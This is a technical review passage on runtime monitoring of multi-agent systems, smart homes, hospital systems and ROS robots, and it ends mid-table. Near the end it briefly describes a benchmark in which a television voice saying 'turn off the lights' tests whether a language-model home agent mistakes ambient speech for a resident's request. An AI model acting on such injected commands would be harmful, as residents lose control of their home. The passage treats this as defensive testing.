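The sanction is an action of the sentinel and part of the protocol, so the sentinel checks its own behaviour as well as Alice's. If it took another action before the sanction, it would detect that it had broken the protocol. Ancona and colleagues call this introspection, and note that it works only if sentinels monitor themselves in exactly the way they monitor other agents.

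The illegal run also shows how timers and exceptions can interfere with each other. Alice never asked for the key, so nothing has switched off her alarms. At 1000, the sentinel would report her for a delay even though it had already put her in jail. The designer needs to make the exception handler cancel the alarms.

### Errors in the printed timeout rules

The Prolog rule for checking a timeout, at least as printed, mistakenly compares the current time with the length of the delay. When Alice enters the key room, the program stores the delay, 1000, under her label. Separately, it adds 1000 and 2000 to the current time to schedule the two alarms. When she asks for the key, the rule tests `CurrentTime > Delay`, where `Delay` is the stored 1000.

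SWI-Prolog's clock counts seconds from the start of 1970, so in 2015 it stood at more than 1.4 billion. The test is always true, and the sentinel would treat every request as late. The intended comparison is presumably with the time at which the delay alarm is due:

$$t_{\text{ask}} > t_{\text{enter}} + 1000$$

If Alice enters when the clock reads 1,431,000,000 and asks 600 seconds later, the left-hand side is 1,431,000,600 and the right-hand side is 1,431,001,000. The request is on time. Storing the sum instead of the delay would correct the rule. The paper's sample traces contain no times, so they could not have exposed the mistake.

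Correcting the comparison alone would not fix the late run, because the rule cancels the alarms only if the request is on time. A request at 1400 would run the handler for late requests but leave the crash alarm set, so at 2000 the sentinel would declare Alice crashed, 600 time units after her request. Ancona and colleagues describe the construct as letting any matching event before 2000 prevent the crash alarm, so the late branch should cancel it too.

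The labels also cause trouble, because $t_A$ identifies Alice but not her visit. Suppose she asks at 600, the keeper refuses, and she comes back to the key room at 900. The program has marked the handlers from her first visit as "done", but the alarm events are still pending. It stores new handlers for her second visit under the same label. When the old delay alarm goes off at 1000, the new handler is not yet "done", so the program reports Alice as delayed after only 100 time units. A separate label for each visit would prevent this. The workshop paper lists managing several timeouts for one agent as future work.

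These errors would cause false alarms, and they occur in a short program whose whole purpose is to detect other programs' failures. None of them affects the idea of the two alarms, and a programmer could fix each in a few lines.

### Crashed or only slow

Even with correct rules, silence until 2000 doesn't prove that Alice has crashed. In an *asynchronous* system, messages may take any length of time and agents may run at any speed. In one possible run, Alice crashes before asking, and the sentinel declares her crashed at 2000. In another, she is healthy, but her request reaches the sentinel at 2001. The sentinel has observed the same events in both runs up to 2000, so it wrongly declares her crashed in the second run too. A longer deadline doesn't solve this, because her request could arrive after that deadline as well.

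*Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) states this limit as a theorem. In an asynchronous system where processes can crash, no program can guarantee both that the surviving processes eventually detect every crash and that they never declare a live process crashed. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone, since a sentinel can avoid missing crashes by declaring every process crashed, or avoid false alarms by declaring none. The proof relies on consensus, the problem of getting processes to agree on a common value. A detector with both guarantees would let processes solve consensus despite crashes, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved impossible in 1985.

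Sabel and Marzullo then keep the first guarantee and allow false declarations, but require that any process declared crashed eventually does crash. After one process declares another crashed, any third process must make the same declaration before receiving the first process's later messages. Two other conditions prevent a process from declaring itself crashed and rule out circular declarations, such as two processes each declaring the other crashed. Together, these conditions ensure that no process can discover from its own messages that a declaration was false.

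Leader election illustrates the difference. Each process has a numbered list of all the processes, deletes those it believes have crashed, and becomes leader when it is first on its own list. If the others wrongly delete process 1, there may be two leaders for a while, but no process can detect this.

A crash handler for the treasure room could follow the same approach by barring Alice from the building before the keeper deals with anyone else. This fits Hägg's description, in which a sentinel may exclude faulty agents. But the handler must be able to stop Alice, and a fail-uncontrolled agent may ignore an order to stop. The guarantee also covers only what the processes can learn from each other, so two agents who each believe they are alone in a real treasure room can still collide.

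If the designer knows a limit on delays, a timeout can prove that something has failed. For example, if a healthy agent's request always arrives within 1,500 time units, then silence at 2,000 is proof of a failure. For DARX, Marin and colleagues make the weaker assumption that limits exist but are unknown, and may apply only after some unknown time. Under this assumption, a sentinel that lengthened its deadline after every false alarm would eventually stop raising them. Fixed deadlines of 1,000 and 2,000 might remain too short forever.

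### Faults that fit the protocol

The sentinel detects an arbitrary failure only if the faulty agent does something that the protocol forbids. Suppose a fault makes the key keeper refuse every request. Alice asks, is refused, leaves, returns and asks again, and every step is legal. Two sample traces in the workshop paper begin with this sequence, and repeating it would never violate the protocol. The sentinel would also miss a keeper who crashes before answering, because only Alice's request has a deadline. If Alice follows every step and leaves with the treasure, the trace is still correct because the protocol has no event for theft.

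A designer can add a deadline for the keeper's answer and an exception raised after, say, five refusals in a row. The exception would also flag a healthy keeper that has good reasons to refuse. In general, a sentinel can only be as strict as the protocol, and a stricter protocol also restricts healthy agents.

Ancona and colleagues leave the choice of handler to the designer, as outside the scope of their work. The choice matters because the sentinel's conclusion may be wrong. If the delay alarm goes off when Alice is only slow, a reminder does little harm. Replacing her is much more disruptive, so it makes sense to do that only when the crash alarm goes off, which is possible because the two alarms have separate handlers. An exception handler runs after the event, so in the illegal run Alice is already in the treasure room when the handler starts. Preventing her entry would require a monitor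 that can block actions.

Handlers can also fail. Under the Prolog rule for exceptions, the protocol can take its next step only if the handler succeeds. If it fails, the monitor is left with a plain violation instead of the planned recovery.

### From one sentinel to several

In 2015 the extended interpreter ran only as a standalone SWI-Prolog program. The group already had working monitors for two multi-agent platforms: JADE, which is based on Java, and Jason, a logic-based agent programming language. Neither monitor supported the new constructs yet, but the group expected only minor syntactic difficulties. Ancona and colleagues report tests and sample traces, but not how many failures the sentinels missed or how many false alarms they raised. Ciccone and colleagues' later timed trace expressions do not replace these timeouts, because their intervals are fixed clock times.

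Much of the group's later work is about dividing the monitoring among several sentinels. Marin and colleagues had objected in 2003 that Hägg's sentinels are bottlenecks and points of failure. Dividing the monitoring helps with the bottleneck but only partly addresses the points of failure, since each group of agents still depends on its own sentinel.

The basic operation, *projection*, takes a protocol and a set of agents, keeps every event that involves at least one of those agents, and removes the rest. For example, projecting a protocol onto agents 1 and 3 keeps a message from agent 1 to agent 2 but removes one from agent 2 to agent 4. Each sentinel then checks the projection onto its own agents.

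If every agent has its own sentinel, some violations go unnoticed. Ferrando gives two examples about doctoral students who are writing a paper. In the first, either Alice should arrange to meet their supervisor Dave, or Carol should arrange to meet their colleague Bob, but not both. If both meetings take place, each of the four sentinels sees only one of them and accepts it, so none reports a violation. In the second example, Alice submits the paper once or twice, and only then may Carol tell Dave that it is finished. No single sentinel sees both the submission and the message, so none can detect that Carol told him too early.

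In 2016, Ancona, Briola and colleagues, in the tutorial *Runtime verification of multiagent systems*, still described the choice of groups as an open issue. That year Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *MAS-DRiVe*, presented an algorithm that draws a graph of which agents interact and finds the clusters that must stay together. A year later came DecAMon, which Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi describe in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*. It searches the protocol for *critical points*. A pair of events $(e_1, e_2)$ is a critical point if no agent is involved in both and the protocol contains one of the following:

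- a choice $\tau_1 \lor \tau_2$ in which $e_1$ can begin $\tau_1$ and $e_2$ can begin $\tau_2$
- a prefix $e_1 : \tau_2$ in which $e_2$ can begin $\tau_2$
- a concatenation $\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2$ in which $e_1$ can end $\tau_1$ and $e_2$ can begin $\tau_2$

At each critical point, one sentinel must monitor at least one agent from each event. In the example of the two meetings, that sentinel could monitor Alice and Carol, Alice and Bob, Dave and Carol, or Dave and Bob. The other two agents can have sentinels of their own. DecAMon combines the requirements from all the critical points, so if Alice must share a sentinel with Bob, and Bob with Carol, all three share one. The result ranges from one sentinel per agent to a single sentinel for the whole system. In every case, the sentinels together detect exactly the violations that a central monitor would.

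Every event in the treasure-room protocol involves the visiting agent, so there are no critical points and a sentinel that follows Alice can check her whole visit. The dock is harder because a truck's arrival involves only the truck, and a worker's move towards it involves only the worker. DecAMon's criterion therefore requires the truck to share a sentinel with every worker who might unload it, which brings back the central monitor. The designer could avoid this by counting the truck as involved in each move towards it.

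These groupings also depend on how the designer records messages. If the designer records a message as one event, it involves both the sender and the receiver. If sending and receiving are separate events, each involves only one agent, so even a single message creates a critical point, and its sender and receiver need a common sentinel. DecAMon also assumes that each sentinel observes all the events of its agents. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022) extend decentralised monitoring to systems in which some events are not observable.

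More than one sentinel may detect the same violation. In another of Ferrando's examples, Alice may submit a paper only once, and a second submission violates both her part of the protocol and the conference's. Detecting the violation twice is harmless, but if both sentinels have handlers for it, both may punish Alice unless the designer assigns the punishment to only one of them.

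## Monitoring homes, hospitals and public buildings

Ancona and colleagues propose controllers for places such as concert halls, where visitors have no protocol to follow. These controllers therefore need a different kind of specification from the one for the treasure room, where a sentinel can punish Alice for breaking the protocol. A specification for a concert hall covers only a few situations and the response to each.

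### A hot and crowded hall

The workshop paper's example is a building for concerts and other social events. If it holds more than 1,000 visitors and the temperature is above 30 degrees, the air conditioning must go on. If it is already on, nobody else may enter. Written as a trace expression, the specification is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Alert} &= (\mathit{crowded} : \varepsilon) \mid (\mathit{hot} : \varepsilon) \\
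\mathit{Response} &= (\mathit{acOff} : \mathit{switchOn} : \varepsilon) \lor (\mathit{acOn} : \mathit{admitNobody} : \varepsilon) \\
\mathit{Check} &= \mathit{Alert} \cdot \mathit{Response} \cdot \mathit{Check} \\
\mathit{Hall} &= \mathit{Check} \mid \mathit{Discard}
\end{aligned}$$

The interleaving in $\mathit{Alert}$ lets the two conditions arise in either order, and $\mathit{Discard}$ skips irrelevant events. In one of the paper's accepted traces, the temperature passes 30 degrees, a concert begins, the visitor count passes 1,000, the controller detects that the air conditioning is off, and the air conditioning then comes on.

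The specification has no event for the temperature falling again, or for visitors leaving. That leads to trouble on a day like this one:

| Time | What happens | What $\mathit{Check}$ requires next |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | the empty hall passes 30 degrees | a crowd |
| 17:00 | the hall cools to 22 degrees | a crowd |
| 20:00 | visitor number 1,001 enters | the state of the air conditioning |
| 20:01 | the controller finds the air conditioning on | admit nobody else |

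People are turned away from the hall when it is a comfortable 22 degrees, because the expression records only that each condition has occurred, not whether both are still true.

$\mathit{Discard}$ also causes problems. As in the dock example, it accepts only events that the rest of the expression doesn't name, so a second reading above 30 degrees before the crowd arrives is a violation, and so is switching on the air conditioning in an empty hall. If $\mathit{Discard}$ also accepted the named events, it could absorb any event, and the monitor would never report a violation. The expression also sets no deadline, so the monitor may not report a response that never comes unless the designer adds the alarms from the treasure room example.

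Temporal logic suits this kind of rule better, since a formula permits whatever it doesn't mention. If $\mathit{crowded}$ and $\mathit{hot}$ describe the present moment instead of a past event, two formulas are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}\,\big((\mathit{crowded} \land \mathit{hot} \land \neg\mathit{acOn}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq D}\,\mathit{acOn}\big) \\
&\mathsf{G}\,\big((\mathit{crowded} \land \mathit{hot} \land \mathit{acOn}) \rightarrow \neg\mathit{admit}\big)
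\end{aligned}$$

The second formula closes the doors as soon as the air conditioning starts, before the hall has had time to cool, so a designer would probably add a delay. Both formulas also rely on an accurate thermometer. A safety margin helps if the thermometer is a degree out, but not if it is stuck at 20.

### A day in a smart apartment

In *Bringing Runtime Verification Home*, El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018) applied runtime verification to data from a real apartment, a two-floor research home with 219 sensors and actuators. One person had lived there, loosely following a schedule and noting when each activity began and ended. El-Hokayem and Falcone replayed the recording of 31 January 2017 from 7:30 to 17:30, reading each sensor once a second, which gave a trace of 36,000 steps. They wrote 22 specifications, which used 27 sensors in total.

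Some of these check the equipment. For each room, the light must come on one second after someone turns on the switch, and stay on until the switch is off:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{switch} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,(\mathit{light} \;\mathsf{U}\; \neg\mathit{switch})\big)$$

A violation shows that something is broken, but it could be the switch, the lamp or a sensor.

Most of the specifications recognise what the tenant is doing. Here "satisfied" means that the activity is taking place, and the monitor starts afresh every second so that it can give a verdict for each one. For example:

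$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{cooking} &= \mathsf{F}^{\leq 5}\,(\mathit{cooktop} \lor \mathit{oven}) \\
\mathit{napping} &= \mathsf{G}^{\leq 25}\,\mathit{bedPressure}
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathsf{G}^{\leq 25}$ requires the bed to register weight now and for each of the next 25 seconds. The monitor therefore has to wait before it can confirm a nap.

The remaining specifications combine the others. The main one is a fire-safety rule that the tenant must not be cooking while napping, $\mathit{napping} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{cooking}$. Another forbids activity on both floors at once, which should be impossible with one tenant.

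The fire-safety monitor uses the verdicts of the napping and cooking monitors for each second as its basic statements, instead of reading the bed and cooktop sensors directly. The hierarchy can have several levels. Five sensors on the kitchen cupboards feed a monitor that reports whether any door is open. A second monitor combines this verdict with those for the fridge, the sink and the motion sensor to detect kitchen activity. A third reports that the tenant is preparing food if there is kitchen activity but no cooking. If someone replaces the cooktop sensor, only the lowest level has to change.

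### The cost compared with a central monitor

Small monitors are much easier to build, because the size of an LTL monitor can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. El-Hokayem and Falcone could not generate a single monitor for the light switches of even a few rooms: two tools each ran for an hour without producing one. If each room has its own monitor, the monitor for the whole home only has to combine a few verdicts. The property "there is some activity in the home" depends on 27 sensors if written out in full, but on only two verdicts, one per floor, in the hierarchy.

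The savings in communication are less clear. The monitors for the tenant's activities sent 24 messages per second. Monitors for each floor and for the whole home added 15, and the rule about two floors added another two. With all the specifications running, the total was 46. El-Hokayem and Falcone give a figure of 54 for a central approach to the floor and home specifications alone. They did not measure this figure but calculated it by adding the numbers of sensors that the three specifications refer to (16 + 11 + 27), so it counts every sensor twice.

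A central computer could instead collect each reading once and use it for every specification. That would take 27 messages per second, fewer than the hierarchy's 46. The apartment in fact already sends all its data to one place. The same computer could also run all the small monitors, so the advantage in building them doesn't require spreading them around the home. Distribution makes more sense when the readings can't all reach one computer, or shouldn't. (El-Hokayem and Falcone did measure a central and a divided version of the light-switch rule for two rooms, and there the divided version saved two messages per second.)

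A hierarchy of monitors can run out of memory even when nothing goes wrong. A monitor for "always $p$" has no final verdict to send to the monitor above it until $p$ fails. While that higher monitor waits, its record of possible states can keep growing. El-Hokayem and Falcone let the designer specify which incoming messages should make a monitor extend this record, which reduced the record's maximum size by as much as 58% in one test.

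Privacy is one reason readings might have to stay where they are. The apartment's sensors send their data over a local network for this reason, and a kitchen monitor that passes on one verdict reveals less than five cupboard sensors that pass on their readings. But a verdict can be more sensitive than the readings behind it. A burglar could use the verdict "the tenant is napping" directly, but would need some effort to infer it from a pressure sensor's readings. El-Hokayem and Falcone did not measure how much an outsider could learn from the verdicts.

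### Recognising an activity from its traces

To judge the activity monitors, El-Hokayem and Falcone compared their verdicts with the tenant's notes. *Precision* is the share of the reported seconds in which the tenant was really doing the activity, and *recall* is the share of the activity's seconds that the monitor reported. The results for 31 January varied enormously:

| Activity | What the monitor looks for | Precision | Recall |
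|---|---|---|---|
| using the computer | power use at the office desk | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| cooking | cooktop or oven on | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| showering | shower water running | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| using the toilet | toilet water running | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| napping | weight on the bed | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| reading | bedroom light on, no dressing or napping | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The monitors evaluated their formulas correctly. The errors arise because the formulas only approximate the activities. The shower monitor misses the time before and after the water runs, and no sensor in the apartment detects whether someone is reading. The tenant's notes may also be off by a few seconds, which matters most for short activities. A formula that works on one day can fail on another. On 21 February, the precision for using the bathroom sink fell from 1.00 to 0.003.

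Faulty sensors are hard to notice in this setting. The recorded values for the oven and the dishwasher never changed, so the researchers left them out when they worked out how often to read the sensors. Perhaps nobody used either appliance, but a dead sensor would have produced the same data, and the cooking monitor would have treated the oven as off.

El-Hokayem and Falcone then tried to improve the napping monitor. Changing the time limits left its precision at 0.43. Adding the motion sensor reduced recall to 0.14, because people who are asleep don't move much. Requiring the bedroom light to be off gave a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97 on the same data.

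The improved monitor may not help the fire-safety rule, which uses the napping verdict. Someone who dozes off with dinner on the stove may well have left the light on, and the improved monitor would miss that nap. For a fire alarm, the old version might be safer despite its many false reports. The right formula for an activity depends on how the verdict will be used, so reusing one formula everywhere is risky.

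Moving the rule to another home has a similar danger, because the same formula may no longer have much to do with fire. El-Hokayem and Falcone applied it to 30 days of data from a home with two tenants and no sensors on the cooking appliances, so opening a drawer, a cupboard or the fridge counted as cooking. If one occupied bed counts as napping, the rule fails on eight of the 30 days, since one tenant can be in the kitchen while the other sleeps. They suggest counting only times when both beds are occupied. But then nobody is up to open the fridge, so the rule would detect little more than a door left open, and would not detect a stove left on.

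### Patients in the wrong room

In a hospital, such mistakes can injure someone. *A Middleware Architecture for Safety Critical Ambient Intelligence Applications* (Coronato and De Pietro, 2010) argues that ambient systems for health care need to meet strict dependability requirements, and so must be checked continuously against properties written at design time. *Tools for the Rapid Prototyping of Provably Correct Ambient Intelligence Applications* (Coronato and De Pietro, 2011) adds a visual tool that generates some of the code and settings from a formal design.

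The properties monitored in homes, hospitals and public buildings are mostly about where people are. *Formal Specification of a Safety Critical Pervasive Application for a Nuclear Medicine Department* (De Pietro, 2009) argues that classic formal methods include neither locations nor movement. An LTL formula can contain a statement such as "the patient is in the injection room", but LTL itself doesn't define a room as part of a department or rule out a patient being in two rooms at once. The paper uses ambient calculus, a notation for places that contain other places and for things that move in and out of them.

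*Uranus* (Coronato, 2012) describes a prototype for a hospital department where patients are injected with a radioactive substance before an examination. They wait in a special room until their radiation level is right for the examination, then wait again afterwards until it is harmless. Each patient wears a radio tag and carries a handheld device. When an antenna reads a tag, the software looks up the patient and the room, and a checker tests whether the patient's current status allows them to be there. If a patient enters the diagnostic room too early, the system messages the patient's device and alerts the staff.

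According to Coronato, the checks would detect a patient in the wrong room, a staff member who calls the wrong patient or enters the wrong status, and a patient who exceeds the time limit for the radioactive substance. The system can also recover from all of these faults. It handles faults in its own equipment less well. If two antennas read the same tag at once, the monitor detects a conflict but can't determine which location is right. If an antenna misses a tag, or a message arrives with corrupted contents, the monitor doesn't detect the fault.

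This list follows from the design, and Coronato reports no detection rates. The missed tag is still worrying because the checker runs only when the system registers a change of room, so a patient whose tag goes unread can sit in the wrong room without triggering a check. A time limit on the patient's next expected detection would raise an alarm in some of these cases.

The second Uranus prototype monitors a patient's blood oxygen. A sensor sends readings to a handheld device, which forwards them over the home network, or over the mobile network if the patient goes out. If the battery runs low, a spare device takes over. With a timer, the system can also detect late readings, though it can't do anything about them. It does not detect corrupted readings, so a wrong oxygen value that arrives on time passes every check.

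### Newborns with low blood sugar

Another way to make a care system dependable is to let a protocol control the software agents, so that they cannot depart from it. In *Improving flexibility and dependability of remote patient monitoring with agent-oriented approaches*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2018) compared five approaches on ten features, such as support for checking in advance and adapting during a run. None was best on all ten. They chose trace expressions with parameters because they knew that approach best, and built a prototype for monitoring newborns with hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar).

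Each baby has an agent that receives sensor readings, and each doctor has one that advises the babies' agents. Ferrando describes a run in his thesis:

1. The baby's agent reports that the baby is one hour old.
2. The doctor's agent replies with the lowest acceptable glucose level for that age, 28.
3. A sensor reports a level of 27, and the baby's agent tells the doctor's agent that it is too low.
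4. The doctor's agent tells the baby's agent to switch to the protocol for severe cases.
5. Under the new protocol, the baby's agent displays a request for an injection of glucose solution.
6. The level keeps falling, so the baby's agent asks for the human doctor.

In this work on remote patient monitoring, the trace expression determines what the agents may do next. This is not runtime verification, in which a monitor would compare the agents' actions with the expression after they act. Ferrando notes that the same expressions could be used for runtime verification with minor changes.

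In 20 test runs with simulated sensor input and up to ten babies, every conversation followed the protocol, but Ferrando points out that the agents can't do anything else. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether babies would be safe. In the example, the reading was one unit below the threshold. If the sensor had reported 29, the agents would still have followed the protocol, but none would have asked for glucose.

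The group also checked in advance that medical protocols follow guidelines. One guideline, for example, forbids diuretics for patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The group used a model checker to confirm that each protocol satisfies the LTL formula for its guideline. This rules out some mistakes in writing the protocols, but a nurse can still give the wrong drug, and detecting that requires a monitor that observes the ward.

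Another 180 runs, all on one machine, tested speed. With one doctor and ten babies, the doctor's agent sent 88 messages in 100 seconds. Ferrando considers about one message per second enough for a doctor with few patients. With five doctors and 500 babies, each doctor's agent sent about ten messages in the same time, but Ferrando expects better performance if each agent has its own machine.

### Conflicting rules and homes run by language models

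Homes now often run on rules that the residents write themselves, such as "if a sensor detects motion, turn on the light" or "if nobody is home, lock the door." Rules that are sensible individually can be dangerous in combination. *SHACR* (2026), a framework for resolving such conflicts, gives an example in which three rules at an apartment entrance share a sensor and interact to leave the apartment unsecured.

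A monitor can detect this by checking the outcome, for example that the door is locked whenever nobody is home, without analysing how the rules interact. But it needs its own evidence that nobody is home. If a faulty presence sensor reports that someone is in when the house is empty, a monitor that relies on the same sensor will not flag the unlocked door.

To test such properties before anyone moves in, *From Ideal to Real* (2026) simulates the occupants with a language model. The properties include keeping the temperature within a set range while people are at home or asleep. The researchers tell the model that it has just woken up in a room with certain devices, give it the state of the home, and ask which devices it would turn on or off and why. This works around the missing protocol, although simulated residents probably behave less unpredictably than real ones.

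Language models have also begun to run homes. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected several models to Home Assistant, a widely used open-source system for controlling a home. They started with the hardest part of the HomeBench benchmark, in which requests mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model in the original tests had scored 38% on this part. They added 50 cases about recovering from failures, including power cuts, failed updates and sensors that disagree. Letting a model act, observe the result and try again helped little with ordinary control of several devices, but looked promising for recovering from these failures.

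They also limited the model to Home Assistant's programming interface. This limit is fairly loose, because the model can still change the home's automations. They had rejected a narrower interface because it excluded administrative tasks. A property about the state of the home, such as the rule about the locked door, is useful here because it applies equally whether a resident, an automation or a language model acted.

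A language model might instead act as the monitor. *SmartBench* (2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 normal and abnormal home situations. Most performed poorly, and models that detected a problem often failed to explain it correctly. Newer models may do better. In El-Hokayem and Falcone's hierarchy, upper monitors accept a verdict from any source, so a learned model could recognise napping, which is difficult with fixed formulas, while a formula still states the fire-safety rule. Recognition errors would still affect the verdict on that rule, so someone would have to measure them for each home.

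Deciding what event occurred is sometimes the hard part of monitoring. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests whether a home agent can distinguish what a resident wants from other sights and sounds in the home. It uses 19 scenarios, acted out and recorded in a real home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Suppose a character on television says "turn off the lights". If the log records this as a request, then turning off the lights satisfies the property "the agent acts only on request", even though no resident asked. To detect the error, the monitor would need events that include who spoke, and a sensor that can identify the speaker.

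## Monitoring software agents and robots

In a home, the monitor may have to infer from microphone audio whether anyone asked for the lights to go off. Software agents are easier to observe because they communicate in explicit messages, and each message can serve as an event. The designer needs a copy of every message, preferably without rewriting the agents, and usually gets it through *instrumentation*, which here means adding code to the platform that carries the messages.

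### One message in a hospital system

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) instruments JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent systems. Its example system helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. The user, called the operator in the messages, talks to a chatbot. An assistant agent handles the requests and consults other agents, such as one that validates proposed plans.

Suppose the operator asks the assistant to validate a plan. The following happens:

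1. The *sniffer*, a Java class that observes all communication between the agents, picks up the message.
2. A second component translates the message into a data record and sends it to the monitor as a web request.
3. The monitor, which runs an RML specification, compares the record with the property and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is "violated", the second component adds this information to the beliefs of a special Monitor agent.
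5. The Monitor agent notices its new belief and warns the agents involved, which can then try to recover.

The record contains the kind of message, the sender, the receiver and the content:

```
{performative:'question', sender:'operator', receiver:'assistant',
 content:{name:'getValidationResult'}}
```

The property prevents the operator from changing the subject halfway. Once the assistant has sent a validation result, the operator must respond to it, for example by accepting the plan, rejecting it or asking for an optimised one. In RML:

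```
Main = Question*;
Question = question Answer;
Answer = (answer_with_constraint ConstrainedQuestion) \/ an_answer;
ConstrainedQuestion = constrained_question Answer;
```

The operator's request matches `question`, so the monitor next requires an answer. If the assistant sends a result, the monitor requires one of the permitted responses. If the operator asks about something else instead, no rule applies and the verdict is "violated".

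The order of the two branches in `Answer` matters. A validation result matches both, because `an_answer` covers any answer from the assistant. RML tries the left branch first, so it correctly requires a response from the operator. If the branches were swapped, the exchange would end at the result, and the monitor would report the operator's correct response as a violation.

The printed specification also has no filter for irrelevant messages. It accepts only messages between the operator and the assistant, but the sniffer captures every message. The assistant's first message to the validating agent is therefore a violation unless something removes such messages.

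Their second property, that an agent must answer a question before anything else happens, has a similar problem. It applies to any two agents, but only to one pair at a time, so the monitor reports a violation if the assistant asks the validating agent a question before answering the operator. Monitoring each pair separately would avoid this.

Some properties concern more than two agents. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) treats a simulation as several traces, one for each agent, one for each group and one for the whole population. The designer has to decide what a statement about a group means. "The patients eventually recover" may mean that each patient recovers at some point, or that at some point all of them are healthy at the same time.

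### Intercepting messages inside a robot

A robot runs several programs, which may plan a route, drive the wheels and move an arm. On many robots, these programs exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS). Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built an early monitoring framework, ROSRV, which intercepts these messages without changing ROS or the robot's programs. They tried it on a commercial robot.

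ROSMonitoring (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) separates intercepting messages from checking them. The designer lists the channels to monitor in a configuration file, and a generator then creates a monitor program and redirects the channels through it. The monitor translates each message into an event and sends it to the *oracle*, a separate program that evaluates the property. The oracle can use any specification language that works on these events.

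RV4JaCa's sniffer only observes messages, whereas ROSMonitoring sits between the sender and the receiver. In its filtering mode, it holds each message until the oracle replies, so it can stop a message that would violate the property, but it also delays every other message.

A monitor that intercepts messages on different channels may receive them in a different order from the one in which the programs sent them, so its trace may be wrong. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added a way to put the messages in order. In the paper's test with a drone's battery, reordering caused delays, but without it the verdicts were often wrong.

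Some information never appears in a message. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes an inspection robot whose control agent did not share its belief about its current location. The researchers had to make the agent publish this belief on a ROS channel before the monitor could use it. Agents can therefore be left unchanged only if the property being monitored concerns what they already communicate.

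### Driving with a box in the gripper

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the framework to long-running tasks, such as driving to another room. ROS 2 communicates about each task over five channels and links the messages with an identifier, which the monitor uses to track which tasks are still running.

They tested this on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. One standard program, Nav2, controls the driving, and another, MoveIt 2, plans the arm's movements. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is folded, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the robot is driving. The monitor receives messages from both, so it can check properties that link them:

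$$\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= \mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{driveRequest} \rightarrow (\mathit{armStowed} \lor \mathit{armCarrying})\big) \\
P_2 &= \mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{armRequest} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{driving}\big) \\
P_3 &= \mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathit{openGripperRequest} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{driving}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The statement $\mathit{driving}$ becomes true when Nav2 accepts a destination and false when Nav2 reports that the task has ended.

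In one scenario, the robot picks up a box and starts a five-metre drive. After two metres, a program sends the gripper a request to open. Without the monitor, the robot drops the box. The monitor prevents this by rejecting the request before it reaches the gripper, so the gripper stays closed and the robot drives on. In the other scenario, the monitor rejects a request to move the arm during a drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not test a request to drive while the arm is extended, which $P_1$ forbids.

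The three properties still allow the arm to move during a drive. Suppose the robot is standing still with its arm stowed when it receives a request to extend the arm, followed a moment later by a request to drive. $P_2$ permits the first request because the robot isn't driving yet. $P_1$ permits the second if the arm has hardly moved. The robot then drives off while its arm extends. The designer could prevent this by also requiring that no arm movement is in progress when a drive begins.

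To measure how much monitoring slows execution, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used short computing tasks instead of robot movements. They ran 7,600 combinations of settings five times each, with and without the monitor. Monitoring made runs take a median of 6.5 times as long. It added about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, depending on the amount of data. The oracle approved every event without evaluating a property, so checking a real property would add more time.

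The ratio looks bad mainly because the tasks were short. A five-metre drive takes seconds, so a 17-millisecond delay at the start would hardly matter, although the monitor would also have to process many more progress messages. The tasks also ran one at a time. Tasks that run at the same time may delay each other because all channels share one connection to the oracle.

Monitors that only detect violations, without trying to stop them, seem to add much less overhead. Running ROSMonitoring this way barely changed the time taken by the simulated inspection robot in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) also found almost no overhead from detection-only monitors on a simulated rover, whether it had few or many places to inspect.

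### When reality departs from the proof

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, first prove an agent correct in a model of its environment and then use the same model to monitor the real environment. The method has four steps:

1. The designer writes the assumptions about the environment as a trace expression.
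2. A program translates the expression into a simulated environment, and a model checker tests the agent's actual code in every situation that this environment can produce.
3. If the check succeeds, the agent runs in a realistic simulator or the real world, next to a monitor for the same trace expression.
4. If the monitor reports a violation during testing, the designer revises the assumptions and repeats the proof. After deployment, a human or a failsafe system should take over.

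Their main example is a cruise control agent for a car. It receives four beliefs from the sensors: whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the model checker has to consider all 16 combinations. The designer assumes that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. These two assumptions rule out six of the combinations.

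The property is that once the car has believed that accelerating is safe, it must again and again either believe this or be braking. With $B$ for "the car believes", this is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(B\,\mathit{safe} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,(B\,\mathit{safe} \lor B\,\mathit{braking})\big)$$

A monitor could never reach a final verdict on this property because of the $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}$. The model checker can prove the property, and the monitor checks only the two assumptions, whose violations it can detect immediately.

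| Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
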